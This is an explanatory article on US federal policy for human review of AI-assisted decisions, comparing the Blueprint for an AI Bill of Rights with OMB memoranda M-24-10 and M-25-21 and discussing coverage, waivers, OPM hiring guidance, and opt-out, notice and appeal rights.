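# Human review of federal AI decisions in the United States: the AI Bill of Rights, M-24-10 and M-25-21

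## The three documents and their legal force

Federal agencies in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about individuals, such as whether to deny someone a benefit, treat a transaction as fraudulent or reject a job applicant. Since 2022, White House policy has addressed whether a human must take part in such decisions and whether the person affected can have a human review the case.

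Most of that policy comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies run their operations. OMB does much of this through numbered memoranda to the heads of agencies, on matters as far apart as cybersecurity and drones. Two of the memoranda concern agency use of AI, and a white paper from another White House office came before them:

- The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint) is a white paper that the Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022. It binds nobody.
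- M-24-10 is the memorandum that OMB sent to agencies on 28 March 2024, under President Biden.
- M-25-21 is the memorandum of 3 April 2025 with which OMB, now under President Trump, rescinded and replaced M-24-10.

### The Blueprint

The Blueprint followed nearly a decade of argument about data-driven decisions. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces that argument to 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for the era of "big data" and the Obama White House warned that data analysis could undercut civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, is an interested party because she helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10. However, the article supports its account of how the Blueprint influenced M-24-10 with quoted passages that readers can check.

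The white paper contains five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before people depend on it and should guard against harm.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Automated systems should not treat people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait.
- **Data privacy.** People should have protection against abusive uses of their data and some say over its use.
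- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put a problem right.

The rules on human review in M-24-10 and M-25-21 derive from the principle on human alternatives in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint is addressed to both companies and government but binds neither. Rule-writers found it useful because its long technical companion describes the practices that would satisfy each principle in enough detail to be copied into an instruction.

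### How the principles became duties

Congress had already ordered OMB to write rules on agency use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020, as Friedler and Selbst recount, required OMB to draft guidance for agencies, with public input, to mitigate bias and unintended consequences. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in the same month, December 2020. The order contains nine principles for government use of AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, transparent and accountable, and requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. No president has rescinded it.

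By 2022 OMB had still not issued the guidance. Congress again required it that year in the Advancing American AI Act, told OMB to consider the principles in Executive Order 13960, and made the inventory a statutory requirement.

President Biden connected this unfinished task to the Blueprint. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, he directed OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The practices were to include, "where appropriate", several derived from the Blueprint and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. One was human consideration and a remedy for people who receive an adverse decision made with AI.

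Friedler and Selbst read this as an order to make much of the Blueprint binding. That seems right about the outcome, but the words "where appropriate" gave OMB a choice, and it could have used the standards body's framework as its main model instead. That framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. OMB followed the Blueprint's approach and named the effects on people that agencies must guard against. The timing also suggests that OMB was not simply carrying out the order, because it published a 26-page draft for public comment two days after Biden signed.

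OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version the following March. It matches the Blueprint almost word for word in places, including sentences on testing a system in its real-world context and part of its wording on human consideration. Yet *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) mentions the Blueprint itself only among further sources of good practice that agencies were encouraged to consult. Agencies therefore had a duty to follow only the parts of the Blueprint that OMB had written into M-24-10.

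### The replacement in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. This removed one of M-24-10's three stated legal bases, but the other two were statutes, so OMB still had to issue agencies some form of guidance. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum in line with a policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI. The deadline was 24 March, and OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April.

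The administration justified the change mainly by the need for speed. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. He also asked for safeguards in proportion to the risk that an AI use is likely to pose, and wrote that rapid innovation must not come at the expense of the American people. In a White House release (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a "widening gap" in AI adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) similarly recasts each agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees its AI use, as a "change agent" and advocate for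 AI.

It is hard to tell how much M-24-10 slowed agencies' adoption of AI, because its minimum practices had been mandatory for only four months when OMB withdrew them. According to Friedler and Selbst, agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in the 2024 inventory. Adoption was therefore well under way, but that count doesn't show how much further it would have gone under lighter rules.

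M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, at roughly 9,700 words against 14,700. Friedler and Selbst nonetheless find the continuity more striking than the change. The definition of AI is the same, agencies still need a Chief AI Officer and a public inventory, and the minimum practices are still compulsory. They identify two substantive shifts. OMB removed every mention of equity and bias, and it moved away from individual protections, dropping the duties to notify people and to let them opt out. Other cuts are harder to interpret. M-24-10 was the first memorandum of its kind and had to explain to agencies what an impact assessment was, so some of the missing detail may have become unnecessary.

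Part of the continuity has a legal cause. The AI in Government Act and Executive Order 13960 both mention civil rights and civil liberties, so OMB could not remove those subjects from its guidance entirely.

| | Blueprint | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 October 2022 | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 |
| Addressed to | Government and private sector | Federal agencies | Federal agencies |
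| Uses covered | Systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline for minimum practices | None | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Force | Never binding | Binding until 3 April 2025 | Binding since 3 April 2025 |

### Comply or stop

Both memoranda work in the same way. When an agency uses software to look for fraudulent benefit claims, for example, officials first decide whether the memorandum covers this use. That depends on whether the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. If the use is covered, the agency must apply the minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for the staff who operate the system, human oversight, and a route to human review for the people affected. If the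 agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the software for that purpose.

The policy gets its force from the last step, which survived the change of administration. M-24-10 required agencies to implement the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using any AI that fell short. M-25-21 requires them to "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply. The obligation applies to the AI function, not the whole computer system around it, so an agency could switch off the fraud software and keep processing claims by other means.

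The deadlines changed, however. M-24-10 gave agencies about eight months to comply. An agency that could not feasibly meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB, before 15 October 2024, for an extension of up to one year. The request had to include a detailed justification and a plan for complying, and OMB would not renew an extension. A full one-year extension would have lasted until 1 December 2025, but OMB rescinded the memorandum well before then. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the new set of practices. It contains no procedure for extensions.

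Under either memorandum, a Chief AI Officer may also waive one or more of the minimum practices on the ground that compliance would increase overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. M-25-21 added an exemption for pilot programmes of limited scale and duration, but the Chief AI Officer must certify each pilot and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but had not exempted them as a class, so an agency can now try out a high-impact system on real cases with fewer safeguards than before.

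The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, although OMB encourages them to. Neither memorandum applies to AI that forms part of a national security system, which the government handles through separate policies. The Department of Defense must follow the minimum practices for its other AI, but it does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses. M-25-21 drops M-24-10's requirement that agencies report aggregate figures for uses they did not list individually.

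The coverage otherwise includes the executive departments, government corporations and the independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 had left out. It does not extend to everyone who spends federal money. Under a footnote in M-24-10, agencies did not have to write the minimum practices into their criteria for federal financial assistance, so accepting a federal grant did not by itself bring a recipient under the rule.

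### What "binding" means

The memoranda bind agencies the way an instruction from the top of an organisation binds its departments. OMB manages the executive branch on the president's behalf and can demand evidence that agencies have complied. Agencies must document their minimum practices and be ready to report on them in periodic reviews, in the annual inventory or whenever OMB asks. They must also tell OMB within 30 days when they grant or revoke a waiver. Under the AI in Government Act, each agency that uses covered AI must publish a compliance plan within 180 days of any new or updated memorandum, and then every two years until 2036.

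This supervision consists mostly of paperwork. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that neither complies nor stops using the AI system. OMB also has few people to check what agencies report. Friedler and Selbst consider it infeasible for its single technical office to oversee thousands of AI uses, and they see the memoranda as deliberately leaving much to each agency's own experts. There is good reason for this, since doctors in a health agency are better placed than budget officials to judge a diagnostic tool. But it means the officials who want to use a system and the officials who check it usually work for the same agency.

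In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB says the memorandum covers only agencies' own use of AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the ...". The footnote belongs to a passage about what should happen if a court blocks part of the memorandum, so OMB evidently expected that somebody might sue. On OMB's reading, a person whom an agency refuses a human review cannot base a claim on the memorandum alone. Any enforceable right has to come from other law, such as a statute that already provides an appeal against the denial of a benefit. The Trump administration kept this limit from M-24-10, where Young used the same words in 2024. The duties in M-24-10 to notify people and offer an opt-out, which M-25-21 dropped, were therefore also instructions to agencies rather than personal rights.

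M-25-21 appears to remain in force, unamended, in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no replacement up to late June 2026. The closest later entry is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contract terms for buying large language models and expires after two years. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on which hiring tools count as high-impact under M-25-21, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It was therefore still treating the memorandum as current policy. A month later the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,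 reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. It is unclear whether the order affects how agencies use AI themselves.

Congress does not appear to have put the minimum practices into statute. The two existing acts require OMB to issue guidance and agencies to publish plans and inventories, while the comply-or-stop rule and the human review provision come from M-25-21. The memorandum has no expiry date, but a later OMB director could rewrite either provision in a new memorandum, as Vought did with M-24-10.

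## Which AI uses are covered

The duty to offer human review, like the other minimum practices, applies only to AI uses that count as high-impact under M-25-21. Agency officials decide whether a use belongs in that category by answering four questions:

1. Is the system AI, as Congress has defined the term?
2. Is its output a principal basis for a decision or action?
3. Does that decision or action have a significant effect on rights, access to services, safety or another listed interest?
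4. Does the use appear on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes? If so, the agency must apply the minimum practices unless an official finds in writing that the use does not meet the definition.

M-24-10 took agencies through much the same steps for its two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

### What counts as AI

Both memoranda use the definition of AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. That definition includes all machine learning, however simple. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that estimates patients' health risks with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

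Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the definition. A benefits calculator that applies a fixed income limit is therefore not AI, even if a mistake in its rules wrongly disqualifies thousands of people. The Blueprint does cover such software because it applies to automated systems in general. Some members of the public asked OMB to add automated decision-making systems to M-24-10. OMB declined in its response to their comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), saying that such systems do not always use AI.

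### From "meaningfully impact" to "principal basis"

The Blueprint covers systems with the "potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources, regardless of how much they contribute to any particular decision. Software that ranks benefit claims by priority would qualify, for example, because a claimant ranked last may wait months for money.

OMB narrowed this trigger in stages. In the draft OMB (2023) released for comment, the lists of presumed uses applied where an agency used AI to "control or meaningfully influence" an outcome. The final lists in M-24-10 use "significantly influence" instead. Young also added that agencies assessing a use must consider whether the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, an instruction missing from the corresponding passage of the draft. Under this test, the claims-sorting software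 is covered only if its ranking is a main reason for something the agency does to the claimant.

Some commenters had complained that the draft definitions could cover innocuous uses, and OMB said it had adjusted the language to clarify the intended scope. It did not explain the words "principal basis". In *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, called for the rules to also cover systems that are not the principal basis for a decision.

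Neither memorandum defines "principal basis." Both refer to "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one, and an AI output could qualify even if an official also relied heavily on other evidence. But the memoranda give no guidance on how heavily an official must rely on an output for it to qualify, and much of the later disagreement comes from this omission.

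OMB could have avoided some of the uncertainty by adopting a closed list of covered uses or tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, both of which commenters proposed. It rejected the closed list because federal agencies do too many different things and because risk depends heavily on context. OMB gave the example of a program that summarises text, which needs very different testing when staff use it on news articles than when they use it to review applications for veterans' benefits.

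### The definitions side by side

| | Rights-impacting AI (M-24-10) | Safety-impacting AI (M-24-10) | High-impact AI (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the output | A principal basis for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity | Produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision | A principal basis for decisions or actions |
| Effect required | Legal, material, binding or similarly significant | Potential to affect safety significantly | Legal, material, binding or significant |
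| Interests protected | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities, including in education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services | Human life and well-being; climate and environment; critical infrastructure; strategic assets | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; strategic assets |

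Friedler and Selbst conclude that the set of covered systems stayed largely the same, which is a fair summary, although some wording changes could matter in borderline cases. M-25-21 no longer protects the climate or the environment as such, and it requires a significant effect where the safety definition in M-24-10 required only the potential for one. The new definition may be slightly wider on rights, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific individual. For example, crime-forecasting software that influences which streets officers patrol fits the new wording more easily.

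M-24-10 required agencies to offer human review only for rights-impacting uses. With the categories merged, M-25-21 applies a single set of practices to all high-impact AI.

### The lists of presumed uses

To save agencies from arguing every case from first principles, OMB attached lists of purposes that it presumes to meet the definitions. M-24-10 has 14 entries for safety and 14 for rights, with some overlap. M-25-21 has one list of 15. Many of the uses most likely to affect individuals are on the lists in both memoranda:

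- **Benefits:** deciding who is eligible for critical government services, and detecting fraud.
- **Law enforcement:** producing risk assessments about individuals, and identifying suspects.
- **Employment:** screening job applicants, and decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal. M-25-21 limits this entry to federal employment.
- **Health care:** diagnosing patients, and allocating care under public insurance.

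Vought removed the entry on the integrity of elections and voting infrastructure. He also removed the education entry, which had included detecting cheating, influencing admissions and determining eligibility for student aid. Federal student loans may still fall under the new entry on benefits and loans, however. Other deleted uses include detecting people's emotions, assessing whether a parent is fit to have custody, and workplace surveillance.

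A deleted use can still be high-impact, because neither memorandum treats its lists as exhaustive and the definition in M-25-21 still mentions access to education. But the use is no longer presumed to be covered, so an agency that uses AI to flag cheating at a federally run school no longer has to explain in writing why the minimum practices do not apply.

M-25-21 also weakens the presumption for the uses that remain. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to be covered if the AI significantly influenced the outcome, and an agency that thought the output was not a principal basis had to make a formal determination. The list in M-25-21 applies only to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this allows an agency to decide informally that its tool is not a principal basis, so that the presumption never arises and nothing has to be written down. But another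 passage requires written documentation whenever an official decides that a use in one of the listed categories is not high-impact. The memorandum makes more sense if such decisions must be documented, because a presumption that applies only after an agency has settled the main question would have little effect.

### Determinations, waivers and pilots

An agency with a listed use can avoid some or all of the minimum practices in three ways.

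A determination takes the use out of the category. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make one, and the officer could not delegate it. The officer needed a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and had to send OMB the scope, justification and supporting evidence within 30 days. The agency also had to certify each year that the determination was still valid.

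Vought relaxed most of this. "An appropriate agency official" can now make the determination and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. M-25-21 does not require a risk assessment for this, and the Chief AI Officer gives the determination to OMB only on request. (A table at the end of the memorandum lists determinations as something agencies must report directly to OMB, but the section it cites covers only waivers.) M-25-21 also encourages agencies to leave decisions about AI risk to the officials responsible for a programme's results, so the person who makes the determination may be the one who wants to use the tool.

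The Chief AI Officer can overrule a determination at any time, and the agency must still publish a summary of each one with its justification.

Waivers have changed much less. A waiver leaves the use in the category but exempts it from one or more of the practices. The grounds are still that following the practice would increase risk or impede operations. The Chief AI Officer must still decide personally on the basis of a written risk assessment, review the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB added the requirements for annual certification and public summaries in the final version of M-24-10, after commenters objected that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion. Waiving a single practice for a high-impact tool is therefore now harder than declaring that the tool is not high-impact, which exempts it from all of them.

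M-25-21 added an exemption for pilots. M-24-10 had excused agencies from the minimum practices only while they evaluated a product before buying it or tested a system under controlled conditions. Under M-25-21, a pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable, and, where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so the effect of these limits depends largely on how strictly each Chief AI Officer applies them. The agency must track certifications centrally, but it does not have to publish summaries of them, as it must for determinations and waivers.

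### A worked example: AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has published the most detailed account of how an agency might apply the principal basis test. On 27 August 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, that encourages them to use AI throughout hiring (Kupor, 2026). The memorandum presents its assessments as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and not as official OMB determinations. If it conflicts with M-25-21, M-25-21 prevails.

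Suppose that an agency receives 300 applications for a post. Its software summarises each one, identifies applicants who seem to lack the minimum qualifications, and recommends 15 people for interview with reasons. This is pre-employment screening, so the agency must start from the presumption that the use is high-impact. On Kupor's analysis, the output is nonetheless typically not a principal basis for the decision if the agency meets these conditions:

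- An authorised official reviews the whole application package, including but not limited to the AI's summary, and evaluates it against the requirements for the job.
- The official justifies the decision from that record, and would reach the same result from the source documents themselves.
- The reasons refer to specific evidence in the application, and the file records the official's own conclusion.

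An official then documents the determination to the Chief AI Officer, for which OPM supplies model wording, and the minimum practices no longer apply.

The result is different if the official reads only the summaries and approves the 15 names. Kupor advises agencies to treat the use as high-impact when officials merely approve the AI's output, or when their written reasons just restate the software's. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how staff use it.

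This reasoning appears to conflict with M-25-21, which states that a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". Kupor accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a use. He argues that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision, which therefore no longer rests on the AI's output. The memo's text partly supports him. A footnote says that AI may be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision, and the sentence on oversight says only that a supervised use *can* be high-impact.

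The argument is weaker where it equates a decision's basis with its justification. An official who sees a recommendation to reject an applicant may read the résumé looking for faults, find one, and cite it honestly. The file would then contain a sound justification taken from the application, although the software had largely determined the outcome. Kupor tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents, but nobody can tell that from the file. And if a decision can have more than one principal basis, the AI's recommendation may still be one of them even after a careful human review.

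Starr, writing as OPM's Chief Information Officer in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, argues that agencies had been too cautious, too often assuming that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames their incentives. A human resources employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In his example, software highlights the lines of a résumé that bear on the minimum qualifications, and the official considers the whole package before deciding. This software seems to support the decision without becoming its basis.

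A tool that recommends whom to reject is a harder case. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he called its treatment of AI that helps to evaluate applicants the "most striking example" of a wider problem in which tools can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. He had seen agencies use similar logic in their public inventories to classify tools that did not directly make a decision. He and Kupor both say that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact. If so, an agency that gave the software that label would only have to test and monitor it, which seems reasonable for a system that may help to reject hundreds of people.

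OPM's conditions are also in tension with its aim of saving time. An official who reads all 300 applications in full gains little from the summaries, so the largest savings come when officials read less. Kupor's guidance leaves some room for them to do so. For résumé screening, he wants agencies to use sampling and quality checks "sufficient to support the official's reliance" on the output, which suggests that officials will rely on it to some extent. For software that scores candidates, the official may review "in summary form" how it derived each score.

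If an official's review before the decision means that the software is not a principal basis for it, M-25-21 therefore no longer requires the agency to offer the applicant a human review afterwards. The agency also no longer has to train the software's operators or monitor its use, although monitoring could have shown whether officials were really reading the applications. Kupor's model wording commits an agency to revisit its determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented, but agencies do not have to adopt that wording. He also tells agencies to keep reconsideration available to applicants they find ineligible. A footnote explains that this creates no new right, so a rejected applicant has only the existing procedures, such as the one for veterans who believe an agency ignored their preference in hiring.

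## Opt-out, notice and appeal for affected people

Three protections matter most to a person whose case AI helps to decide: the option to have a human decide instead, notice that AI played a part, and human review after the decision. The idea of offering them together comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. M-24-10 required agencies to provide all three, with exceptions, but M-25-21 requires only human review after the decision.

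### The Blueprint's fifth principle

The principle of "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" responds to a practical complaint. People often have no alternative to an automated system, the White House wrote in 2022, or must go through a cumbersome process to reach a human, and many lose benefits or services as a result. The principle has four main parts:

- **Opt-out.** People should be able to choose a human alternative conveniently "where appropriate", and should not be worse off for doing so. What is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, on accessibility and on how harmful the system could be.
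- **Human review.** If a system fails or makes an error, or if someone wants to contest its effects, a person should reconsider the case promptly and be able to put it right.
- **Human consideration before high-risk decisions.** In sensitive domains such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a human should consider the case before an automated system directly affects a prison sentence or medical care, for example.
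- **Public reporting.** Operators should regularly publish the number and type of requests for review, the average and longest waiting times, and figures on who chooses the human alternative.

The advice on human review is the most detailed. If a reviewer overrules the system, the new decision should take effect throughout the system, and the operator should undo the consequences of the old one. Where a system can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, review should be available immediately or, if possible, before the harm occurs.

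The White House cited the failure of a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance, which wrongly flagged people whose files contained slight discrepancies. They lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves or have a person review the case. In another example, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. She found out what had gone wrong, but her doctors were afraid to override the system.

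The five failures on the White House's list involved state benefit systems, elections, a hospital and a private company. None was a federal agency's decision, so M-24-10 would not have applied. They show what can go wrong without human review, but not how often such failures happen in federal agencies.

### Opting out

M-24-10 required agencies to give people a prominent and accessible way to "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". This duty applied only to rights-impacting AI, and only "where practicable" and consistent with other law. The memo describes the option as especially important where people could reasonably expect an alternative, or where the lack of one would limit access to a service.

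Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out if they used the AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. Otherwise, anyone planning a fraud would opt out. But the exception also denied the choice to honest claimants like those in the unemployment case, though they would still have had the rights to notice and appeal.

A Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out on two grounds that did not apply to the other practices. The first was that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because it put a protected group at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable concern, since officials can be biased too. The second was "undue hardship on the agency", which seems easier to show than the usual ground, an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. So even under M-24-10, the opt-out was the easiest of the three protections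 for an agency to avoid.

The Biden administration's best-known example of an opt-out was for face recognition at airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses machines that compare a photo of each traveller with the one on their identity document. In the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), officials said travellers would "continue" to be able to decline the scan without being delayed or losing their place in line.

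The word "continue" matters because TSA already offered this choice. Its spokesperson, Alexa Lopez, said in Nextgov/FCW's *How TSA’s opt-outs for biometric screenings informed White House AI policy* (2024) that the agency had done so since it first deployed the machines. TSA had also described its approach to OMB during the drafting of the policy. The example therefore doesn't show that M-24-10 changed airport practice, although other agencies would have had to introduce something similar.

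It also shows that people can use an opt-out only if they know about it. Lopez pointed to signs and on-screen messages at the more than 80 airports then using the machines, but some lawmakers and privacy advocates questioned how clear the policy was to travellers. The programme had reached more than 250 airports by the time of *Comply To Fly?*, the Algorithmic Justice League's report on travellers' experiences up to June 2025, and TSA planned to expand it to 430.

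Vought removed the opt-out duty in M-25-21. TSA can still let travellers decline the scan, but the memorandum does not require it to. Agencies now have to offer an opt-out only in exempt pilots, and only "when possible". Oddly, someone may be able to refuse a benefits tool during a small trial but lose that choice when the agency adopts the tool for everyone. One possible justification is that the choice makes up for safeguards that a pilot may lack.

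### Notice

M-24-10 required two kinds of notice. The first told people that an agency was using AI. For rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems, the agency had to publish a plain-language description in its AI use case inventory. It also had to notify people who interacted with a service that relied on the AI and were likely to be affected by it. M-24-10 recommended, but did not require, that agencies give this notice before the AI took any action that significantly affected someone, which would also have given that person time to opt out.

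The second kind of notice followed an adverse decision and applied only to rights-impacting AI. If an agency's use of AI led it to deny someone a benefit or treat their transaction as fraudulent, for example, the agency had to notify them. The notice had to include a clear way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. During an active criminal investigation, the agency could delay the notice until a later stage, such as shortly before a trial.

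Neither notice had to explain how the AI had reached its result. Young told agencies to follow any existing duty to give reasons, and suggested in a footnote that a good explanation might include the data behind the decision and the general design of the system. Some commenters wanted stricter or more detailed notices, while others thought the draft requirements were already too burdensome. OMB replied that government decisions vary too much for a single standard of notice.

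The seven minimum practices in M-25-21 include neither kind of notice. A month before OMB issued the memorandum, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, urged OMB to keep M-24-10's transparency provisions, including notice to "negatively affected individuals". The ACLU later welcomed the memorandum for keeping remedies and appeals but said that removing express notice of adverse decisions weakened transparency.

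Agencies must still publish inventories of their AI systems, but these do not list individual decisions. A person can learn from an inventory that an agency has a scoring model, but not whether the model scored their own application. Few people are likely to consult an inventory unless they already suspect that AI was involved.

### Human review and appeal

M-24-10 required agencies to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate" to people who wanted to contest the AI's negative effects on them. M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure that affected individuals have access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate".

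The wording of M-25-21 is firmer in one way, because it drops the phrase "where practicable", which limited the duty in M-24-10 and gave agencies room to argue that they lacked the staff or money. But the words "when appropriate" are ambiguous. Everyone affected should have access to a human review if the words qualify only the chance to appeal, but if they also qualify the review, an agency can decide that neither is appropriate. The comma before the phrase slightly favours the second reading, and the memorandum gives no examples of when a review would be inappropriate.

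M-25-21 also extends the duty to all high-impact AI. Under M-24-10, for example, OMB presumed that AI used to enforce export controls was safety-impacting but did not list it as rights-impacting. An exporter whose shipment an agency blocked because of such a system might therefore have had no claim to human review under that memorandum. M-25-21 has a single list of presumed high-impact uses, which includes export control enforcement, so the review provision now applies.

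Both memoranda let agencies use an existing appeals process and tell them not to place unnecessary burdens on people who appeal. M-24-10 also required agencies to create another form of human oversight when the law, government-wide guidance or impracticability prevented them from offering an appeal. Officials might, for example, have checked a sample of the AI's decisions. M-25-21 drops this requirement. Its general duty of human oversight may fill part of the gap, but it does not specifically address people who cannot appeal.

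Both memoranda leave out much of the Blueprint's detail. Neither sets a time limit for reviews, requires the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, or directs agencies to publish waiting times. An agency could therefore call a review "timely" without giving the public any figures to check.

### A refused home loan

Suppose that a federal agency lends money directly to home buyers, and it refuses an application mainly because a model gave the applicant a low score. The score is then a principal basis for the refusal. Both memoranda presume that they cover this kind of use: the list in M-24-10 includes underwriting mortgages and allocating loans, and the one in M-25-21 includes requests for federal loans. If the agency has not made a determination or granted a waiver, the applicant's position is as follows:

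| | Blueprint, if the agency follows it | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency tells the applicant | That it uses an automated system, how to opt out, and how the system contributed to the refusal | That it uses AI, that this led to the refusal, and how to contact the agency and use any right of appeal | Nothing about AI |
| What the applicant can choose | A human decision-maker, where appropriate | A human decision-maker, where practicable | Nothing, unless the model is part of a pilot that offers an opt-out |
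| What the applicant can contest | The refusal, before a person who can reverse it | The refusal, through human consideration where practicable | The refusal, through human review and appeal when appropriate |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also applies to government lenders, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. But a lender that gives "insufficient income" as the reason does not have to disclose that this conclusion came from a model.

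An appeal can be less useful when the applicant doesn't know that a model was involved. For example, a model might treat a seasonal worker's four months of pay as a full year's. If the applicant knows about the model, they can ask what figures it used and point out the mistake. Otherwise, they may assume that an official considered the application and judged the income too low, and so send the wrong evidence or decide not to appeal.

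How much this matters depends on the reviewer. An official who recalculates the applicant's income from the original documents should find the mistake without help, but one who only checks whether the score was below the lending threshold probably won't. M-25-21 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

### A change of approach or a shorter text?

Friedler and Selbst see strong continuity between the two memoranda, but they call the loss of notice and opt-out a "targeted removal". They think it suggests a move from individual redress, which lets people challenge their own results, towards risk regulation, which tries to make a system safe overall through testing, assessment and monitoring. Both are useful, because a lending model can perform well in tests and still be wrong about a particular applicant.

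They find further evidence in the merger of the two categories of covered AI, because the European Union's AI Act also puts safety and fundamental rights under a single heading. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly calls the merger a "change in orientation".

Friedler contributed to both the Blueprint and M-24-10, and so had a stake in the provisions that OMB removed. The texts still support Friedler's argument on notice and opt-out, where OMB removed entire duties. They support it less well on redress in general, because M-25-21 keeps human review and applies it to more systems. People can still contest a decision under the memorandum, but it no longer helps them avoid an automated decision or recognise one afterwards.

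Some of the cuts may only have removed redundancy. Vought wrote of reducing "redundancy and unnecessary burden", and Friedler and Selbst accept that this could explain certain changes. For example, M-24-10 had two instructions on monitoring, one general and one about discrimination, and the second could seem superfluous once OMB had merged the categories. Friedler and Selbst still think it more likely that OMB meant to weaken the protection against discrimination. Redundancy could also explain why OMB dropped the alternative to an appeal, since M-25-21 already requires human oversight of all high-impact AI.

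M-25-21 does not give a specific reason for removing the notice and opt-out requirements. A wish to reduce burdens on agencies is a more plausible motive than avoiding duplication. An opt-out requires an agency to keep enough staff to do the work without the software, and a notice requirement means changing its letters and procedures. Other laws often require agencies to tell people about adverse decisions, but they do not generally require them to mention AI, and nothing else in M-25-21 lets people choose a human outside a pilot.

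### Review rights that do not depend on OMB

The memoranda create no rights for the public, but some people have a right to human review under other laws. Some commenters feared that an agency could use a waiver to avoid a notice requirement in another law. OMB responded in 2024 that the minimum practices supplement existing legal requirements, which would still apply. M-25-21 also tells agencies to continue to comply with applicable law.

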